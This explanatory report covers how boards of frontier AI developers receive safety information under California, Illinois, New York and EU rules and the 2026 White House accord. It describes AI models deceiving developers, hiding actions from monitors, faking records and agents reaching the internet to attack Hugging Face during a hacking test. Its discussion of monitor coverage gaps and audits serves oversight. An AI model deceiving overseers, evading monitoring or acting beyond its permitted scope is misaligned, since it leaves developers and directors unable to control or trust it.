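Alphabet and Meta also have control staff with useful experience. An internal auditor who has spent years checking whether engineers removed someone's access to payment systems could check whether they disconnected a test from the internet, without needing to understand how the model works. The audit committee oversees internal audit at both companies, so she could report her findings to directors without relying on the AI team's managers.

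Securities law gives executives another reason to be careful, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about something material, and regulators can pursue the executives personally. Alphabet told shareholders that the full board discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively". This is probably true, since the company could face legal trouble if it were false. But those discussions could be mostly about products, spending and competitors, and a vague but accurate statement about safety may be legal.

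Founder control can also make it easier to delay a model for safety reasons. As long as the founders support the delay, directors who serve with Page, Brin or Zuckerberg need not fear that impatient shareholders will replace the board. OpenAI's directors had no such protection from investors and staff in 2023. But the benefit depends on what the founders want and know, and a founder who relies on the same summaries as the other directors could be just as badly informed.

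Alphabet and Meta could extend these strengths to AI. Meta would have to change very little. Its directors could add frontier models to the quarterly privacy briefings they already receive, and they could hire a separate assessor with the right technical skills who would meet them without management present.

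## State and European laws on what must reach the board

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice, but most of the information they call for goes to governments or the public. None of the new laws requires that directors receive information on catastrophic risk as thorough as the quarterly privacy reports Meta's directors receive under a federal order.

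### California's channel for staff concerns

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known company that met both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies probably meet them now. xAI, for example, had passed the computing test by January and has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue would count.

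California's SB 53 requires a large developer to give its safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must update her every month on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

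Management therefore can't keep a report from the board by deciding it is unfounded. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule, but SB 53 makes it a legal duty. That would also make it easier for a Delaware court to fault a board that had no system for receiving these reports.

If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. An employee who feared the chief executive's reaction, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI, could send evidence through the channel, and the company would have to share it with the other directors within three months. But the exception doesn't expressly forbid anyone from telling the accused person, and the other officers who receive the report may work for that person.

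The Institute for Law & AI thought the quarterly updates would give boards an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That seems too hopeful, because many concerns will never enter the channel:

- The rule covers only reports made through the channel. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring did so by email, and a company wouldn't have to show its directors an email like that.
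- The law guarantees the channel only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team.
- Contractors fall outside it, although developers often hire them to test models.
- A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who has found a broken monitor may have no idea whether it could lead to harm on that scale.

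The Act also protects fewer employees from retaliation than it allows to use the channel. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from punishment only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. If her name leaks and her reasons prove weak, she may have no claim under this part of the Act even though she followed the rules.

### What California learns about internal models

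A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Its directors should want to read these summaries, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to send them a copy.

The public can't get the summaries either, because the law exempts them from public records requests. A director of a Delaware company could use her inspection right to request a summary, but she would have to know it existed.

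SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "internal governance practices" for ensuring it follows the framework. The developer could use that description to promise that every test result will go to a board committee, or it could say only that its executives meet regularly.

The penalties give a developer a reason to keep its published framework vague. Breaking that framework carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to share staff concerns with directors is in the Labor Code instead, where the Institute for Law & AI put the maximum government fine at $10,000. If a developer wrote the quarterly sharing into its framework, the larger penalty could apply to that too. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against doing so, so a board that wants the commitment in writing may have to insist.

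### The European Code's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly the catastrophic risks in California's law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter divides the work into four responsibilities. For large companies, it suggests who should hold each one:

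- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. It belongs with a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or with another "suitable independent body".
- Ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs with the executives who run research or products, because their work creates the risks.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking what they do. At least one executive who doesn't run research or products should do this, such as a chief risk officer.
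- Assurance means telling the board, or the other independent body, whether all of this is adequate. It belongs with someone like the head of internal audit, backed by outside reviewers where appropriate.

The board's role is therefore to oversee the process and receive the assurance. Such assurance could have helped BP's directors. But the chapter doesn't specify how often assurance must reach the board or what it must contain, so a head of audit could arguably comply by sending one reassuring page a year.

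The option of "another suitable independent body" is a further weakness. Google's internal safety councils would be hard to describe as independent, but the measure doesn't specify how independent the body has to be.

Small companies get a clearer instruction. Their boards should periodically assess the risk process themselves, for example by approving the yearly review of the safety framework. That review must list any failures by the company to follow its framework, and the reasons for them. Directors of large developers would find that list at least as useful, and they could ask for it.

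The chapter also requires boards to check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". A committee that oversees risk could cite this when it asks for its own staff, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) doesn't appear to have.

One of the chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. Such a survey would make a good accountability indicator because it would help a board that sees few complaints judge whether people are afraid to speak.

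The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can choose how. The Act itself doesn't assign any of this work to directors.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask a developer for evidence that its board oversees risk, and a company would be in a weak position if its minutes showed one short discussion a year. But the Commission may not have enough people to ask often. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security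 chapter wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the office enforcing it needed many more technical staff.

### Audits in Illinois and safety frameworks in New York

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

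The company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists the state's emergency management agency and attorney general as the report's other recipients, but not the company's directors. It adds that the company must also publish a redacted report. Directors could read the summary on the company's website, but they should ask for the full report because the redacted parts may describe the weaknesses that matter most.

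Illinois requires quarterly summaries of staff concerns for directors, an anonymous reporting channel, and monthly updates to employees. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presented them as going beyond California's law. California's directors arguably get more than Illinois's, since the company must share the reports and responses themselves.

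New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive their safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act has no whistleblower provisions, so it lacks even California's quarterly route to the board. A general New York law protects employees who report public dangers, but it doesn't ensure that directors see their reports.

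| Law | Item | Recipient | Frequency | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff concerns and the company's responses | Officers and directors, except anyone accused | At least quarterly | $10,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal model use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
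| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code | Assurance that risk management is adequate | Board or another independent body | Not specified | None under the Code; fines under the AI Act |
| EU Code | Report on each model's risks | The Commission's AI Office | By release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | None under the Code; fines under the AI Act |
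| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries of staff concerns | Officers and directors | Quarterly | Apparently $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit results | Public, emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public | Reviewed at least yearly from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

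### When the regulator knows more than the board

Suppose that on 5 January 2027 engineers in California discover that a model has been deceiving them during ordinary coding work. It has hidden some of its actions from the company's monitors, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53 this is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it to the state by 20 January. Illinois's deadline is 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), so a report there would probably be due by 8 January.

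Neither deadline applies to the directors. If an employee reported the deception through the anonymous channel, the company would have to tell the directors by the end of March. But if nobody used the channel because everyone assumed management was dealing with it, these laws would never require the company to tell them.

The regulator might not hear about a serious incident either. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The remaining definition covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but excludes deception during tests meant to bring it out. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied. A board that received only the reports sent to the state might not have learned of the attack.

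In Europe, the AI Office gets an unredacted report on each model, which includes management's case for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that case would fail. It also gets at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The chapter doesn't require a company to give its directors any of this, although they must oversee the whole process.

Five samples are useful but can easily miss a problem. If 7% of transcripts contained a faked record, roughly the share METR found in the Hugging Face case, five transcripts picked at random would include no faked records about 70% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a board committee should be able to do the same.

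Lawmakers may have left boards out partly because the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its internal affairs, and for many of these companies that is Delaware. A board can make up for most of this omission with a standing order that anything sent to a regulator about safety also goes to the directors the same day. It should also ask for the assessment behind each summary, because California's incident form calls for only a "short and plain statement", which the company's lawyers will have helped write.

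### OpenAI's second framework

A company can separate its legal promises from its wider safety policy, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of the new laws, and named it as the company's official framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains a separate document.

Not For Private Gain pointed out several commitments that appear only in the older document, the Preparedness Framework. It calls for halting further development when a model reaches a critical capability level, and has the Safety Advisory Group judge whether safeguards are good enough. It also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, whereas the newer framework says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. Because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its official framework,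 the campaigners doubted OpenAI's commitment to the practices it had left out.

OpenAI said the new document applies the relevant parts of its existing approach to specific legal duties. The two frameworks use different definitions. The Preparedness Framework's scope, for example, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model, so it can cover models that the laws don't.

Both readings are plausible. A company that wants to go beyond the law has a good reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of a document it can be fined for violating, because the threat of fines might stop it from making them. But it also risks less by breaking promises made elsewhere. OpenAI had already been accused in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It disputed the accusation, but the episode may have made its lawyers more careful. OpenAI still can't ignore the Preparedness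 Framework entirely, because SB 53 also penalises materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The newer framework is better for directors in one respect. It correctly places the SSC at the OpenAI Foundation and requires OpenAI to present material changes in the framework to the committee. But the section on incidents mentions only "appropriate internal teams" and outside authorities, so the committee might not hear that someone had broken the rules.

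The framework also assigns the legal duties to subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't name the Irish directors or describe what information they receive. If they are mostly employees, as directors of subsidiaries often are, OpenAI could follow the Code's suggestion that a board oversee risk without involving anyone independent.

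The same problem could affect SB 53's quarterly reports, which go to the directors "of the large frontier developer". If the developer is the subsidiary, the law gives the parent company's directors no clear right to the reports. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, might not receive them either, because his agreement with the company covers what management regularly sends to the parent's board. OpenAI could avoid the problem by sending the reports to both boards and to the SSC.

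## The White House accord: auditors who report to a board committee

Under most of the new laws, safety information goes to governments or the public. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 would give directors more of it, including reports from auditors who don't run the safety controls.

### What the companies agreed to

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

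- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and the people who check them.

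Under the fourth layer, the committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls and the internal and external auditors", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems these teams and auditors find.

Directors who get reports from several sources can compare them. In the earlier example of the faulty monitoring tool, directors might have received the head of safety's green square alongside an auditor's note that the tool had missed one kind of behaviour for six weeks. But they can make this comparison only if the auditors' reports reach the committee unedited, and the accord doesn't stop management from merging all the reports into one summary, as BP did.

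The National Law Review pointed out that the accord doesn't specify how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. For example, the accord doesn't give the committee the power to stop a release, although a company could, as OpenAI has.

The accord doesn't define "independent" either. Stock exchanges generally require independent directors on audit committees, even at companies with a controlling shareholder. SpaceX could therefore give the job to its audit committee, but Elon Musk could still vote those directors out.

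### The dates agreed in December

CNA reported that members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and announced the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted that the accord is still nonbinding.

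An auditor who starts in December may have no agreed standard to test against until late January, and will probably have little to report when the committee first meets. The directors could easily spend that meeting just confirming that the team and the auditor are in place.

The White House statement, as CNA reported it, doesn't name any company's committee or auditor. OpenAI had already named four outside assessors in November and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro.

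Four of the companies already have board committees that could do this work. Anthropic's safety and risk committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) seem natural choices, and Alphabet and Meta could each use the committee that covers AI.

### The three lines

Other industries have long used internal audit to check what managers tell the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains this role through the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The table applies the model to the faulty monitoring tool.

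| Line | Its job | What it would do about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Build and run the models, and manage the risks this creates | Engineers find the gap and repair it |
| Risk oversight | Help the operating teams and challenge their work | A risk manager asks how much agent activity the tool covers |
| Internal audit | Check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and tell the board | An auditor picks some agent runs, checks whether the tool recorded them and reports any gaps to the directors |

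Internal auditors usually report to the board through its audit committee. People in the profession call internal audit the board's "eyes and ears". A chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that account.

The accord's internal team could belong to either risk oversight or internal audit. If it reports to the head of safety, it is probably part of risk oversight, and the directors would still have nobody inside the company independent of management. The accord also makes the team responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. Auditors can check repairs without losing their independence, but if the team designs the repairs, it will later have to judge its own work.

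Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had an internal audit function. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, does have one.

### What internal auditors would test

Schuett suggested that auditors start with the developer's own safety tests. They could check how the company decides which dangers to test for, since a report on the test results may omit dangers that nobody tested for. They could also sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who build a model often help test it and have reasons to play down bad news.

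Auditors could interview staff to find out whether teams follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality, and could hire outsiders to attack the company's security. Schuett also thought auditors could receive staff concerns and take them to the board. Employees could then take complaints about the chief executive to someone who doesn't work for him.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audits into three kinds. Model audits check the model's abilities and safeguards. System audits cover the technology and routines around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have and how problems reach them.

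The Hugging Face incident shows why a developer needs more than one kind of audit. A model audit might have found that OpenAI's agents were good at hacking, which OpenAI was already testing. A system audit could have found that the monitors didn't run on those tests. A governance audit could have found that the on-call staff had no rule for when to alert the SSC.

Governance audits are the cheapest and stay relevant longest, but a developer that relies on them alone can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues gave the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company with written policies for handling security risks. It did not fix a known weakness, and hackers exploited it in 2017.

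Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge only whether a control looks sensible. They need interviews, incident records and sometimes system logs to find out whether it works. A committee should therefore ask what evidence the auditors saw before relying on their conclusions.

### Staffing, timing and limits

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company and can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but people outside the company may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and creates more chances for secrets to leak.

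Gomez and colleagues favoured an in-house head of internal audit who brings in specialists as needed. The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, began in 2018 with an outside firm doing all its internal audits, and by 2024 it did most of them itself.

Companies usually audit their highest-risk areas once a year. By the paper's figures, major AI models were being released about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases out of date. More frequent audits would take engineers away from their work, including safety work. Continuous audits, in which software checks the controls all the time, would interrupt people less, but someone would have to check the software.

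When something goes wrong, a company can also order a quick review, which takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered one around 26 May, when a team first saw agents on the internet, a six-week review would have finished on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An eight-week review would have finished ten days after the attack began. So quick reviews are too slow to replace a rule that staff alert the directors the same day.

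Schuett also acknowledged that internal audit slows things down, that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He warned of "assurance fatigue", when a board gets so many uncoordinated reports that it misses the gaps between them. A committee that receives everything the accord lists could soon have this problem, so someone should coordinate the reports without changing their findings.

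A board therefore shouldn't be reassured just because an audit team exists, though this is no reason for a developer to do without one.

### How a financial audit compares

Outside auditors have checked companies' accounts for well over a century. At a listed American company, the board's audit committee hires the auditor, sets its fee and can dismiss it. If the auditor leaves, the company must tell investors within four business days. These rules prevent a finance director from quietly replacing an auditor who asks awkward questions, though auditors can still make mistakes.

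The auditor checks the accounts against detailed accounting rules that the company didn't write. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair in all material respects under those rules. This doesn't mean that the business is well run or will survive.

| Question | Financial audit of a listed American company | External audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and dismisses the auditor? | The board's audit committee | The company; the accord doesn't specify who within it |
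| Who qualifies? | Registered accounting firms that meet independence rules | Not specified |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Established accounting rules | None yet; the companies plan minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 |
| What does the opinion assert? | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" |
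| Who sees it? | Anyone, because the company publishes it | The board committee; the accord doesn't require publication |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A government appointee isn't essential, since companies choose their financial auditors too. It matters more whether the directors or the managers choose the auditor. Under the December timetable, management could hire the auditor a month before the committee has to meet. The directors should insist on approving the appointment, even if that means missing the deadline.

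An auditor's independence also depends on what else it sells to the developer. A firm that helped design a developer's monitoring system would find it awkward to report that the system didn't work. American rules bar financial auditors from many kinds of consulting for the companies they audit, and a committee could put a similar rule in the safety auditor's contract.

I think "operating as intended" is the weakest phrase in the accord. Before July 2026, OpenAI mostly used its chain-of-thought monitors on its own staff's coding agents. An auditor could have truthfully reported that those monitors were operating as intended, but the report would have been of very little use to a director because the monitors didn't run on the hacking tests that led to the attack.

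The auditor should therefore also judge whether the controls are adequate for the risks. This is harder, because developers have no equivalent of accounting rules to define adequate monitoring. Until such rules exist, the auditor could report the facts separately from the judgement. For example, the auditor could state that monitors covered 80% of agent activity, describe the other 20%, and explain why they thought the gap was acceptable or not. Directors could then disagree with the judgement without redoing the test.

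### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. In principle, these evaluators could find problems that a yearly audit would miss, because they could follow the work as it happens and choose what to look at next.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first group in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four assessors are AI research organisations, and ITPro described their work:

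- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training to help find and fix unwanted behaviour.

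Their reports go to different audiences. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its discoveries. Apollo will publish two reports. It is less clear whether any of the four will report directly to the SSC. But if OpenAI counts them as its external evaluators under the accord, an independent board committee should receive their reports.

That committee should ask for more than the public versions. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. The directors should see the removed passages and a list of the refusals, since these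 may show which subjects management least wants to discuss.

The assessors have much less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

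This last rule is a serious problem for a board that wants unfiltered information. An employee in Mira Murati's position before Altman's dismissal would be unlikely to want the company told before she could speak to an assessor. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to interview other staff and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Both points are fair, but assessors still have to make those requests through OpenAI.

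Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual researchers, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its point about METR comes from OpenAI's footnote.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also raised a problem that more access wouldn't solve. The outside researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Assessors who could read every message at OpenAI would probably need AI to sort through them too. A director should ask how much of the evidence a person read, and how the assessors checked the rest.

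Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought OpenAI's claim to be meeting the accord was plausible, but he concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. I agree, because the accord asks for an independent assessment of the controls, and that assessment can be narrow, whereas Altman promised employee-level access.

The assessors don't replace internal audit either. Their assignments mostly concern models, training and monitoring. None of the four, as ITPro described them, will check whether OpenAI's managers tell the SSC about incidents on time.

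### Promises without penalties

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but no federal agency supervises it. The newsletter AI Central objected that the companies had promised only what they already did, since every frontier developer had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight.

That objection is partly right, but auditing a company is different from testing a model. In late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independent was checking how developers governed themselves or whether they followed their safety frameworks. Meta's committee charter requires no regular report on AI safety. If these companies do what they agreed to, several boards will receive information they didn't receive before. The risk is that a company will merely relabel an existing safety team as its internal auditors and add one item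 to a committee's agenda.

The lack of penalties matters less once an auditor has sent directors a written warning. Under Delaware's oversight duty, directors who consciously ignore such a warning could face a claim from shareholders, even though the audit was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, might also pursue a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord. But shareholders and the Commission would first have to find out, and the accord lets companies keep the audit reports private.

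The accord's defenders can reply that voluntary standards sometimes become law. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Illinois has already made yearly outside audits mandatory from 2028. The National Law Review argued that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests could outlast detailed technical rules, which would soon go out of date. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) gives a 120-day deadline for a federal report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes it due around the start of February 2027. Officials could use that report to propose such a duty.

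AI Central also warned that if the largest developers write the standards and those standards become law, smaller competitors will have to pay for teams and audits that the large companies already have. The worry is reasonable, but lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as California did with its heaviest duties.

Schuett supported internal audit but didn't want society to rely on companies adopting it voluntarily, because developers shouldn't be able to "grade their own homework". A law based on the accord would still have to specify who hires the auditor and what the auditor must judge. If the law copied the phrase "operating as intended", a developer could pass every audit by designing its controls to do very little.

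## A board safety report, item by item

Under the White House accord, board committees should receive reports from managers and auditors, but the accord doesn't specify which figures those reports should contain. The companies' own safety frameworks are often no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a framework clearly states what risk information senior managers and the board regularly receive, in what format and how often.

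| Score for reporting to senior managers and the board | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 50% | Amazon, G42 |
| 25% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| 10% | Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Cohere, xAI |

These scores probably overstate how much the companies tell their boards, because reports to executives count as well as reports to directors. Amazon scored 50% for naming the executives who would be told that a model had crossed a threshold. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sends its results to a "Frontier AI Governance Board" whose members are its own managers. OpenAI's reports go to its Safety Advisory Group, which is also internal. Of the four highest scorers, only Anthropic earned its score partly for what it sends its directors. OpenAI scored much higher on a separate criterion, receiving 90% for having a board committee that can demand information.

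The scores reflect only what companies have written, so a company with a good private routine could score badly. Stelling and colleagues also assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 changes. They work or worked at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation that helped G42 write its framework.

Even so, companies could improve their governance fairly easily, since board committees and internal audit have existed in other industries for decades. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The gap was smaller for risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

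### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Stelling and colleagues took their vocabulary from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of the level of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the protections work, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's filters.

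A company sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own, or development stops until it does. Both thresholds depend on the company's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. Any two of these three values determine the third.

In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The company must then secure the model to a specified level to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a test score to a yearly probability is still difficult.

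The risk tolerance is the part that most clearly belongs to the board. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it, as the US aviation regulator does by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator does this for AI, and none of the twelve companies has published a tolerance that combines a probability with a severity. If the directors don't choose one, managers in effect choose it by deciding which safeguards are good enough.

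Directors need to see both indicators in a pair because either can mislead on its own. Relying on filters that stop 97% of attacks may be fine if the model has little ability in chemistry, but reckless if it could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

A key control indicator becomes an accountability indicator only if the board uses it to hold management to an agreed limit.

### A quarterly report for an invented developer

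Larkfield is an invented frontier AI developer, and its figures are illustrative. Its board's safety committee receives this page after a bad third quarter.

| Item | Last quarter | This quarter | Agreed limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the hacking threshold | 21 points | 12 points | None | Background |
| Internal agent activity monitored | 78% | 91% | At least 90% | Accountability |
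| Planted violations detected | 54 of 60 | 51 of 60 | At least 90% | Accountability |
| Containment failures | 0 | 1 | 0 | Accountability |
| Near misses | 6 | 14 | None | Background |
| Longest time from first signal to escalation | 20 hours | 14 days | 24 hours | Accountability |
| High-severity fixes overdue | 1 | 3 | 0 | Accountability |
| Expired exceptions still in use | 2 | 0 | 0 | Accountability |
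| Exceptions granted | 3 | 7 | None | Background |
| Safety posts filled | 85% | 77% | None | Background |
| Safety computing power used, against plan | 96% | 71% | None | Background |
| Staff concerns raised | 4 | 9 | None | Background |
| Audit findings that management disputes | 1 | 2 | None | Background |

### Capabilities and monitoring

The distance to a capability threshold is the threshold score minus the best score that testers could get from any of the company's models. Larkfield's threshold is 60% on a fixed set of hacking tasks. Its best model solved 39% last quarter and solves 48% now, so the distance is 12 points. If the best score keeps rising by nine points a quarter, it will reach the threshold in about four months.

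Larkfield's testers produce this figure, and an outside evaluator repeats a sample of the tests. When the estimated time falls below six months, management has to show the committee that the next level of safeguards will be ready. If it can't, the committee holds back further training.

The estimate is rough because progress isn't steady. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. The calculation also requires a numerical threshold, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having such thresholds. METR noted that under the European Code of Practice, companies should define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company that follows the Code should always have some distance to report. If a threshold is defined only in words, the committee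 should read the testers' written judgement and any dissent.

This item is background data because managers shouldn't be penalized when the distance shrinks. If they were, they would have a reason to test the model less thoroughly. The committee should judge them on whether the safeguards are ready in time.

The monitored share of agent activity is the fraction of the company's internal agent-hours that monitors checked. The total number of agent-hours should come from the systems that allocate computing power, because a monitoring tool counts only the work it covers. Larkfield's agents worked for 4 million hours. Monitors covered 99.9% of the 3.2 million hours of routine coding, but only 55% of the 800,000 hours of training and safety tests.

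The overall figure of 91% is within the limit, but nearly half of the riskiest work was not monitored, so the committee should apply the limit to each kind of work separately. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI described in March 2026 covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, according to Blockchain News, but not the tests behind the Hugging Face attack that July.

Monitoring is a good accountability indicator because managers control it and an auditor can check it against computing records. If coverage of any kind of work falls below the limit, the team responsible has 30 days to extend monitoring or stop the work.

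Coverage doesn't show whether the monitors notice anything, so Larkfield's internal auditors also plant violations. They insert records of agents breaking known rules, such as copying a password, without telling the monitoring team which ones they planted. The indicator is the share of planted violations that the monitors detect.

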